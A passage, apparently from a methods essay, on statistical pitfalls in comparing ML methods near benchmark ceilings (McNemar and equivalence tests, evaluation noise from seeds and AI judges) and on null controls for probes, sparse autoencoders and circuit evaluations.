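A researcher who sees a tie in accuracy and then looks for another measure has many to choose from. Nadgir and colleagues list six dimensions besides accuracy. If two identical methods are compared on six independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one apparent difference is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If the paper reports only a measure that showed a difference, it will appear to have found a real advantage.

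The simplest protection is to decide in advance what to switch to if the benchmark saturates. CORE-Bench is a partial example, because its developers set aside a private test set of other papers when they built it, to use once an agent passed 80%. A team that expects its baseline to score near the ceiling can likewise name a second measure, such as the number of labels needed to reach 95% accuracy, before it runs the comparison.

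If the team chooses a measure only after seeing the results, it should say so and list every measure it tried. It can then test the apparent advantage on new data, using the same measure. Nadgir and colleagues disclose a similar choice, made after GPT-5.1 did far worse with a newer version of Codex CLI. They used the older version for GPT-5.1's reliability runs and the newer one for the other four agents. Because they report this, readers can allow for it when comparing GPT-5.1 with the other agents.

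Researchers who switch to a new measure also have to test the simple baseline on it. A new method for sorting customer messages may beat other language-model methods on cost and speed, but the baseline, which only counts words, will probably beat them all. Changing the measure helps the new method only if that method beats the baseline on the new measure.

A real advantage on another measure supports a claim about that measure only. The randomised study supports the claim that people reproduced results in about half the time with an agent, but not that they could reproduce results they otherwise couldn't. Similarly, ELMo's shorter code means that a probe learns parts of speech more easily from the first layer, not that the layer contains more grammatical information or that ELMo uses it.

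## How much a tie can rule out

People who say a tie shows nothing and people who use it to pick the simpler method both assume something about how far apart the methods could really be. The 200 customer messages are enough to check that assumption with numbers.

### Confidence intervals near 100%

If the messages are a random sample of the team's mail, each method's score is an estimate of its accuracy on all of the mail. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around the estimate, calculated so that such ranges contain the true accuracy for 95% of samples. For a score p on n items, the most common formula is

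p ± 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n]

Near the ceiling this formula fails, because p(1 − p) shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by adding terms that don't vanish:

{p + z²/2n ± z √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]} / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Correct out of 200 | Common formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 196 (word counter) | 96.1% to 99.9% | 95.0% to 99.2% |
| 198 (new method) | 97.6% to 100.4% | 96.4% to 99.7% |
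| 200 (perfect score) | 100% to 100% | 98.1% to 100% |

The common formula gives the new method an interval that extends above 100%, and it gives any perfect score an interval with no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is larger when the true accuracy is near 100%. A method with a true accuracy of 98% gets all of 100 items right about 13% of the time, and the interval then misses the true value. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests.

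Both methods sorted the same messages and agreed on 196 of them, so the large overlap between their Wilson intervals isn't the right basis for comparing them.

### The test on four messages

McNemar's test uses only the discordant items. If the two methods are equally accurate, each discordant message is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The new method won three of the four and lost one. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven when the methods are equal. For b wins and c losses, the exact two-sided version is

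p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c), where m is the smaller of b and c

and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (If b equals c, p is 1.) Here this gives 2 × (1 + 4)/16 = 0.625, so equal methods would produce a split this uneven more often than not.

The new method could not have reached significance on this test, even with a perfect score. It would have corrected all four of the word counter's errors and added none, giving a p-value of 2/16 = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With five errors to correct, a perfect score gives 0.0625, and with six it gives 0.031. The baseline therefore has to leave at least six errors for a significant improvement to be possible.

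Other versions of the test can reach significance with a less lopsided split. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against the exact version because it is too conservative. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, its false-alarm rate averaged 2.0%, when 5% was allowed. The paper recommends either the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, or the asymptotic version, which compares (b − c)/√(b + c) with a normal distribution.

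| Version | Observed split, 3 to 1 | Perfect rival, 4 to 0 | Baseline errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.625 | 0.125 | 6 |
| Mid-p | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 5 |
| Asymptotic | 0.317 | 0.046 | 4 |

A perfect rival would be significant on the asymptotic test but not on the other two, so researchers should choose which version of the test to use before they see the scores. Over many experiments, the asymptotic test keeps its false alarm rate close to 5% (5.37% at worst in these scenarios). But when exactly four messages are discordant, two equally good methods split them 4 to 0, in one direction or the other, one time in eight. The exact test is a sensible choice for planning because it doesn't rely on an approximation when there are so few items.

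### A headroom check before the experiment

Researchers need only the baseline's results to do this calculation, so they can follow Chen's advice to screen for headroom by counting errors before they build or run anything else. The table shows how many of the baseline's errors a new method must correct to get an exact p-value below 0.05, for each number of new errors it makes.

| Errors the new method adds | Corrections needed | Highest baseline score on 200 items |
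|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 97% |
| 1 | 8 | 96% |
| 2 | 10 | 95% |
| 3 | 12 | 94% |

Only the baseline's real errors leave room for improvement. If two of the word counter's four errors are due to wrong labels, a method that is always right gets only two more messages correct, and the p-value for the difference is 0.5.

Passing the check means only that a significant result is possible, and it may still be unlikely. Suppose the new method's true rates match those in the example, so that it corrects an error on 1.5% of messages and adds one on 0.5%. By a standard power calculation, the team would need roughly 1,600 messages for an 80% chance of detecting that one-point advantage.

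When a test has several levels of difficulty, researchers may be able to find headroom without collecting more items. *Compress and Forget* (2026), a study of how compressed language models cope with distracting information, runs its main McNemar test at the level where each model is farthest from both ceiling and floor. This is a good way to choose a level, provided researchers base the choice on the level's difficulty and not on how much the methods turned out to differ.

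### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A p-value of 0.625 is easy to misread as evidence that the methods are the same. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial whose investigators made this mistake. They compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the planning calculation had called for 1,800, so they had about a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

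Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never evidence for it. A high p-value may mean that the methods are equal or that the test was too small. At a ceiling, the test is always effectively small because there are few discordant items.

The four discordant messages even lean towards the new method. A Bayesian comparison can give the probability that one model is better than another, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. If we assume beforehand that every win rate on the discordant messages is equally likely, the probability that the new method is more accurate is 81%. That is weak evidence, but it would be odd to call it evidence that the two methods are equally accurate.

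Several inconclusive results can also give a clear one when combined. In Altman and Bland's other example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack were significant on their own, yet the combined data showed a 22% reduction in deaths. If the team repeated its comparison on five separate sets of 200 messages and got a 3 to 1 split each time, each set would have a p-value of 0.625, but the combined split of 15 to 5 would have a p-value of 0.041.

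### Equivalence and non-inferiority

To claim that two methods are equal for practical purposes, a researcher has to state how large a difference would matter, called the margin, and then show that the real difference is smaller. An equivalence test does this with two one-sided tests, which check that the new method is neither better nor worse by more than the margin. Both tests pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test has a 5% false-alarm rate.

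For the messages, the difference is (3 − 1)/200, or one point in the new method's favour. The simplest interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.645 √[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / √n

which runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points. It fits inside a margin of three points but not inside a margin of one. By this calculation, the data support the claim that the methods are within three points of each other and don't support the claim that they are within one.

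The formula behind the three-point result relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful with only four discordant messages. Tango's score interval, a standard alternative for paired results, runs from about −0.9 to 3.3 points, so it fails the three-point test. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian interval they tried was too narrow on small tests. A careful team would report the example as borderline at three points, and could claim equivalence within four if it had chosen that margin in advance.

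Often only one direction matters. A non-inferiority test checks whether a method is worse than another by more than the margin, so it uses only one end of the interval. The new method passes with a margin of one point, since the interval's lower end is −0.6 or −0.9. A team that wants to keep the word counter needs the opposite test, because keeping it could mean giving up as much as 2.6 or 3.3 points of accuracy. To argue for the simpler method, the team therefore needs to show that it is non-inferior, and a tie with a high p-value doesn't show that.

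Published claims of equality rarely include either test. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that compressing a language model left its accuracy practically unchanged, and none had a margin stated in advance. Singh also ran both kinds of test on 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, collected from public records. The counts below follow from Singh's totals.

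| | Equivalent within 2 points | Not shown to be equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | 11 | 379 |
| No significant difference | 110 | 1,207 |

Of the 1,317 comparisons with no significant difference, only 110 (about 8%) had enough evidence to show equivalence within two points. Most of the rest were too small to show either a difference or equivalence.

The 11 comparisons in the top left are consistent, because with enough items a difference can be clearly real and still smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports four such cases among 12 models. McNemar's test on 900 matched pairs of puzzles detected a language gap for each of the four, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was ten points.

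### Choosing a margin

Whether two methods count as equivalent can depend on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares designs for routing text to different parts of a language model. Five of ten pairs of designs are equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in prediction error, and all ten are equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

The paper includes a useful control, a different kind of router whose error is 0.033 lower than the best error among the other designs. The 90% interval for this difference is 0.025 to 0.041, so the measurement can detect differences between some routers. But the paper also reports results for a margin of 0.05, and at that margin the control would have counted as equivalent too. A margin is too wide if designs count as equivalent under it even though the researchers regard the difference between them as real.

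Near a ceiling, a margin that sounds strict can be very loose. If the word counter's true accuracy is 98%, a perfect method is only two points better, so a three-point margin makes the two equivalent. A method that is 95% accurate would also count as equivalent, even though on 10,000 messages a month it would make 500 errors and the word counter would make 200. A margin should be smaller than the headroom, and stating it in errors is often clearer.

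A smaller margin needs many more items. For a margin m and a share d of discordant items, Singh gives the required number as

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) √d / m]²

and describes this as enough for 80% power when the methods are truly equal. It gives only about 60%, because the estimate can then miss the margin on either side. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives 80% and raises every requirement by 39%. With 2% discordant items, as in the example, the corrected formula asks for about 190 messages at a margin of three points, 430 at two and 1,710 at one. If the methods really differ by one point, no number of messages will reliably show that they are within one.

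### How easy items produce equivalence

Equivalence is easier to show when both methods score near the ceiling. The number of items that one method gets right and the other gets wrong can't exceed their combined errors, so methods scoring 98% and 99% can disagree on at most 3% of items, while two methods scoring 70% could disagree on as many as 60%. Fewer disagreements mean a narrower confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, whatever the reason the methods agree.

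Suppose the team adds 1,800 very easy messages, such as automatic delivery receipts, and both methods sort all of them correctly. The discordant messages still split 3 to 1, and the exact p-value is still 0.625. But the difference is now 2 in 2,000, or 0.1 points, and its interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.26. The methods now count as equivalent within one point, although the team has learned nothing about how they handle difficult messages.

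Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) prove in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that removing items on which two models agree doesn't change the strength of the evidence for a difference between them. They recommend dropping items on which the models are unlikely to disagree, and they cut a large question-answering benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the items useful for detecting a difference. Dropping those items would make equivalence harder to show, because it raises the share of items on which the models disagree.

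The result with the 1,800 receipts is correct if nine in ten of the team's real messages are that easy, because the two methods would then have almost the same accuracy on the team's mail. But the claim is about that mix of messages and would not hold for a folder of sarcastic ones. Sun and colleagues' theorem implies that repeated runs on the same messages would not help.

### A ceiling does not hide a worse method

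The new method can get at most four more messages right than the word counter, but it can get up to 196 fewer. If it had added six errors and corrected none, it would have scored 190, or 95%, with an exact p-value of 0.031. The test could therefore have detected that loss, although it cannot detect even the largest possible gain of four messages.

Smith and colleagues' comparison of probes had the same asymmetry, so a tie at the ceiling still shows that the new method is unlikely to be much worse than the baseline on these messages. If the method's main attraction is lower cost or better privacy, this may be all its developers need to know.

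Kübler and colleagues designed their test for engineers who make a language model cheaper to run and want to know whether it has got worse. They use a one-sided exact McNemar test, which checks only for a decline. Five new errors with no corrections give a p-value of 0.031, while the two-sided test needs six to reach the same value. In one experiment, reducing the memory a model needs lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points over several datasets. A comparison that treated the two sets of scores as independent could not distinguish this drop from noise, but the item-by-item test gave a p-value of 0.000017.

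A one-sided test is valid only if the researchers chose the direction before seeing the scores. Choosing the direction afterwards, to match the scores, doubles the false-alarm rate.

### Noise between runs

McNemar's test treats each method's answers as fixed, but the same language model may give different answers when it is run again. Kübler and colleagues explain that this happens even when the model always picks its most likely next word, because computers round their sums and the order of addition can change with the hardware or the number of requests handled together. A discordant message may therefore result from rounding rather than from a difference between the methods.

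Training adds more variation. In the routing study, two copies of one design that differed only in their random seed had significantly different prediction errors (a gap of 0.013, 95% interval 0.005 to 0.021). A test that compares one trained copy of each method can therefore correctly detect a difference between the copies but provide little evidence about the methods. The same problem affects measurements of sparse autoencoders.

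GPTQ and AWQ both compress a language model by storing its weights at lower precision, and both use a small sample of text to decide how. Singh compared them on eight combinations of model and benchmark, drawing the sample five times for each. In five of the eight, changing only the sample could reverse which method scored higher.

Models with nearly equal totals also disagreed on many items. In one combination, GPTQ led AWQ by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but GPTQ alone solved 9.1% of the problems and AWQ alone solved 8.5%. Of the 1,707 public comparisons, 145 had exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of those the original and compressed models got different items right.

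To make a claim about methods, researchers should train each one several times and report how much the score varies between runs. If the new method scores anywhere from 196 to 199 depending on the seed, a single score of 198 is weak evidence of how well the method performs, even on these 200 messages.

### Noise from AI judges

Many benchmarks have no fixed right answers, and another language model grades the responses. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how large a difference must be for such benchmarks to detect it. Nine AI judges scored responses from dozens of systems from 0 to 5, three times each, for a total of about 350,000 judgments.

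The error in a system's average score has several parts. The two main ones for this argument are

error variance = (system-by-item variance)/(number of items) + (system-by-judge variance)/(number of judges) + smaller terms

The system-by-judge part is a particular judge's tendency to like a particular system more than other judges do. Adding items doesn't reduce it, so a benchmark with one judge has a minimum detectable difference that more items can't remove. Anand calculates this difference as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

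The resulting noise floors for the study's four sets of items ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand then collected 60 improvements that published papers had claimed on judge-scored benchmarks and converted them to the same scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points, below every measured floor. Seventeen of the 60 were on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and all 17 were below the floor of 0.54 measured for its full 80 items.

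The comparison with MT-Bench is the strongest evidence, because most of the other claims came from benchmarks whose noise Anand had not measured. The floors may be somewhat high, because the panel included one deliberately weak judge and one outdated one. MT-Bench's own grading instructions also gave a lower floor than the study's general instructions (0.56 against 0.61 on matched data with 30 items), but even 0.56 is more than three times the median MT-Bench improvement of 0.17.

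A gain below the floor may still be real, because a small improvement and no improvement would both usually end up there. The floor assumes that the claim is meant to hold for other judges. If the claim is only that one named judge gives the system higher scores, the floor is lower because that judge's preferences are part of what is being measured, but few readers would find that claim interesting.

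Judges agree much more when asked which of two responses is better, but this also biases them towards whichever response comes first. In Anand's data, the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. That is larger than the median improvement among 53 published win rates, which was 7.0 points. Even with the order balanced, 37 of the 53 were below the floor for one judge.

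Repeating the judgments is a useful check only if the judge runs again. When Anand first repeated them, 99.8% were identical to the originals because the service had stored the earlier responses and returned them. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

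## Whether tests of mechanism can tell a real finding from a random one

Researchers can support a claim about mechanism without a higher benchmark score, but they usually rely on other scores, such as how accurately a probe predicts a property or how well a description predicts when a feature is active. These scores can fail in much the same way as a saturated benchmark. If a method with random parts scores about as well as the real one, a high score is not evidence for the mechanism.

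Researchers can check for this with a null control, which randomises whatever the claim gives credit to and repeats the test.

### Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) made the idea popular among researchers who use probes. A probe may predict parts of speech accurately because the activations represent them, or because it has memorised the usual answer for each word. To separate these explanations, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so every "refund" might have label 7. Because the labels are random, a probe can do well on them only by memorising.

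A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. For example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only seven points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar.

Hewitt and Liang found that small neural networks, then a popular kind of probe, were much less selective than linear probes with similar accuracy. ELMo's two layers nearly tied on accuracy. Probes were clearly more selective on the second layer, while Voita and Titov's code length ranks the first higher. Both measures are reasonable ways to break the tie, but they disagree because selectivity penalises activations that make it easy to memorise words and code length does not.

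### Looking for features that are known to exist

SAEs are harder to check because nobody knows which features a real language model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore begins with artificial activations. Each is a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 directions from a fixed set of 3,200. The paper then trains four kinds of SAE on these activations, each with the correct number of features, and checks whether the learned directions match the true ones.

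A good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found three out of 3,200 (counting a feature as found if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.8). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%, so the features could be recovered.

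A second version made some features far more common than others, as in real text. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

This second result is less damaging than it looks, because some features were far more common than others. The most common appeared once in every 16 samples and the rarest once in every 316,000. If an SAE finds exactly the most common 7% to 9% of features, those account for 50% to 59% of all feature appearances. The equal-frequency result is harder to excuse, because no feature in that test was more common than another.

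### SAEs with random parts

The second half of the study uses real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller relative of Gemma-2-9B. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which stores each feature's direction. The study trained ordinary SAEs and three controls:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
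- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change. Only the decoder and the thresholds for activating a feature learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

The paper's abstract reports that these controls "match" trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it. Probing uses only the best feature for each concept. Causal editing changes one fact while leaving others alone, for example by altering the features for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still gives French as the language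 spoken there.

The table shows average scores over three runs for one kind of SAE, BatchTopK.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for causal editing comes from the soft-frozen one. No single control matches the trained SAE on both, because the frozen decoder is well behind on editing and the soft-frozen decoder is behind on probing.

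The soft-frozen SAE is also partly trained, because a cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37°. By the paper's calculation, a given feature has practically no chance of lying that close to one of the random starting directions. But a direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, so the SAE can still learn a good deal about the model. However, a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a turn of 18°, lowered the probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

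The study's significance tests distinguish the controls more clearly than its abstract does. They cover two kinds of SAE on three layers from two language models, and two ways of choosing the random weights. On probing and causal editing combined, the trained SAE was significantly better than the frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder controls in 39 of 48 comparisons, but significantly better than the soft-frozen control, which is partly trained, in only 2 of 12. Three runs per SAE are too few to conclude from the other ten comparisons that the trained SAE and the soft-frozen control perform equally, but the results do show that this control is harder to beat than the other two.

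On two of the three layers, the causal editing test had little room to show a difference between trained SAEs and the controls. Its score is the average of how often the chosen fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on those layers, and the controls scored close to that.

### An audit of the SAE tests

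Many SAE papers rely on SAEBench, a collection of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first measured how much its scores change when nothing about the SAE changes. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

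minimum reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores, and 2.776 is the usual value for a t-test with four degrees of freedom.

| Test | Average score | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
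| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The 113-dataset test from Kantamneni and colleagues' study is far less noisy than the five-dataset version, so it can detect much smaller differences.

The last two tests have problems beyond noise. Spurious correlation removal takes a probe that confuses, say, profession with gender, removes the SAE features most associated with gender, and measures how much of the confusion disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks that recognition of other professions drops less. Chanin tracked four SAEs through training and found that, when the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as training went on. Taken at face value, this would mean training makes an SAE worse, but reconstruction and probing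 improved over the same period. The spurious correlation removal score also fell for two of the four SAEs at its standard setting of ten features.

Chanin then used artificial activations with known features to test whether better SAEs score higher. On spurious correlation removal at its standard setting, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 features, the trained SAEs' scores had a correlation of −0.64 with their true quality.

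Probing did much better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when the probe used 16 features and the SAE was large enough to cover at least some of the features involved. But on the simplest tasks, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A test of mechanism can therefore saturate for the same reason as any other benchmark.

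The random seed used in training matters too. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each and computed 34 scores. On nine of these scores, each seed produced a different winner, though three winners picked at random from four variants would all differ 37.5% of the time. Better evidence comes from one-feature probing on five datasets, where the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the choice of variant for only 5%, so someone who trained each variant once would mostly be comparing seeds.

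### Whether the random controls really match

By the audit's figures, the 0.03 interpretability gap between trained SAEs and the controls is larger than the minimum reliable difference of 0.016, so "match" is too strong a word for the result.

The comparison is only approximate. Chanin's threshold comes from a published SAE and an average over 1,000 features, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained its own SAE and scored 200 features in a single run. When Chanin used 200 features, the standard deviation for a trained SAE was about 0.010, which would raise the threshold to nearly 0.04. A gap of 0.03 would then be too small to establish a difference, though establishing a match would require an equivalence test.

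Causal editing shows another limit of the audit's threshold, which covers only the noise from repeating a test on one SAE. It can't show whether one way of training SAEs is better than another. The soft-frozen SAE leads the trained one by 0.008, twice the minimum reliable difference, but over three runs the two scores had standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.049.

Chanin also ran two controls that help explain the near-ties. One shuffles the decoder so that each feature gets another feature's direction. The other gives the whole SAE random weights and adjusts it to activate the usual number of features.

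| Test | Trained SAE | Decoder shuffled | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on a few datasets | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing on 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

All six averages fall when the entire SAE is random, so the tests can usually distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned nothing. But shuffling the decoder doesn't change the probing or interpretability scores, because those tests use only how active each feature is and not its direction.

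The frozen-decoder and soft-frozen SAEs both have trained encoders, so their good probing and interpretability scores show that an encoder can learn useful features to go with random directions, not that random features score as well as learned ones. The frozen encoder is the better control for that question. It did clearly worse on probing, and only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

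The paper's main conclusion still holds for claims about directions. A probing or interpretability score cannot support the claim that an SAE has found the directions a language model uses, because any other set of directions could be attached to the same encoder without changing the score. Causal editing does depend on the directions, but the soft-frozen SAE's result suggests they don't have to be very accurate.

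The random scores also give readers a better reference point than guessing. A random SAE reaches a probing accuracy of 0.744, because some of its thousands of features will happen to correlate with almost any concept. The trained SAE reaches 0.858, which is about 0.36 above the 0.5 expected from guessing but only about 0.11 above the random SAE.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Some mechanism claims are about circuits, small sets of connected components that are supposed to carry out a task. To test a circuit, researchers usually replace the signals from everything outside it and compare the output with that of the whole model. If the output probabilities are similar, the circuit gets a high faithfulness score.

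Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score ranks the better of two equally sized circuits higher. They judged a circuit by how often it gave the right kind of answer on new prompts, which for most tasks meant the same answer as the whole model. The tasks included predicting which name completes a sentence. They used four automatic methods to find the circuits. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

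Most of these mistakes were small. Following the score lowered accuracy by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, and with only 100 new prompts, some of the apparent mistakes could be sampling noise.

In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made about 50,500 pairs of circuits by editing published ones. The table gives the number of wrong choices for each kind of replacement signal, with percentages calculated from their totals.

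| Replacement signals | Wrong choices | Wrong by at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 2,879 (5.7%) | 333 (0.7%) |
| Averages over many prompts | 7,824 (15.5%) | 2,968 (5.9%) |
| Zeros | 16,234 (32.1%) | 10,607 (21.0%) |

The table shows that the choice of circuit can depend heavily on how the test treats the rest of the model. Its evidence that researchers should always take replacement signals from other prompts is weaker than it appears, because the accuracy measure also replaces signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts. The first row therefore compares two measures taken under the same conditions, and they would agree more often for that reason alone.

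Geng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the replaced signals, which give the parts inside the circuit inputs they would never get in normal use. They took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and searched for original signals to restore, with up to 50 attempts per pair. This corrected the ranking for 96 pairs, on new prompts as well as those used in the search. Because the search allowed so many attempts, the result shows that the replaced signals can cause mistakes, but not how often they are the main cause.

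### Scoring an explanation without reading it

To name an SAE feature automatically, researchers give one language model texts that activate the feature, and it writes an explanation, such as "complaints about late delivery". A second model then scores the explanation. In a common scoring method called fuzzing, the second model receives short texts with certain words marked and classifies the marked words as fitting the explanation or not.

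Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the way the software prepares these texts can give away the answer. The study used 1,001 stored scoring runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Most of the texts that activate a feature are 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation on the ninth. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, and never looks at the explanation, has a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that read the explanations had 0.838. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the "yes" and "no" items, so guessing gives 0.5.)

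The stored runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code. If the marks on the "no" items were in random places, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would not be significant. But another rule, which only counts the marks, scores 0.969 wherever they are. The software puts more marks on "no" items, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9.

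Chen also derives a limit on what any such rule can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + D)

D is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks on "yes" and "no" items. It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. A benchmark designer could therefore remove this shortcut by drawing the marks for both kinds of item from the same distribution. Every rule that uses only the marks would then score 0.5 on average. Chen has not yet built such a test.

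A score of 0.838 can't be taken as evidence that an explanation is good when the ninth-token rule, which ignores the explanation, scores higher. This doesn't show that the language models relied on this rule. They rarely followed it on the 16 items per model where it gave the wrong answer.

Chen ran a fairer test by cutting texts at random points, so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The commercial model Jev then predicted how active each of 49 features would be on every token. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given each feature's own explanation, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations between features. For the open model Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. These scores are much lower than those on the original data, but they are better evidence that the explanations contain real information.

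### Stable averages and unstable features

Explanation scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation and the wording of the explanation, and also compared three SAE designs. For one type of score on a small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE design for less than 7%.

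They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

A reliability near 1 means a feature gets about the same score each time, and a reliability near 0 means the differences between features are mostly noise. When only the sample of examples changed, none of the four types of score exceeded 0.35 on either language model. Rewording the explanation reduced reliability less, and the score based on predicting activations token by token had a reliability of 0.86 on the small model.

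The lists of best features were just as unstable. For three of the four types of score, the top ten features from two draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict. With around 250 features, that is fewer than one shared feature on average.

This seems to conflict with Chanin's audit, in which the interpretability score hardly changed between seeds, but that score was an average over 1,000 features, where the errors on individual features mostly cancel out. van der Ben and colleagues also found stable averages. An average can therefore support a claim about a whole SAE, but a claim about one feature needs repeated tests of that feature. For example, someone who says that a feature represents complaints should check that its score stays high on several new sets of messages.

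### Random networks and missing activations

The controls so far randomise the SAE or the explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) randomised the language model instead. SAEs trained on networks with random weights got automated interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the activations of trained networks.

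A random network still receives real text, and its activations depend on the words in that text. A sparse autoencoder could easily find a feature in such a network that responds to "refund", and the explanation "the word refund" would be correct. But the feature would reflect the text, not anything the network had learned to do with it, so an interpretability score alone can't support the claim that training produced a mechanism.

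A similar problem affects methods that ask a second language model to describe the first one's activations in words. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on benchmarks from earlier papers and found that the second model could do well without access to the activations, because it could work out the answers from the input text. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected the second model's knowledge rather than the first's.

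A better benchmark would test for information the input doesn't reveal. For instance, researchers could train a model to believe a false fact and check whether the description mentions the false version. A describer that relied on its own knowledge would give the true fact instead.

### Tests that survive

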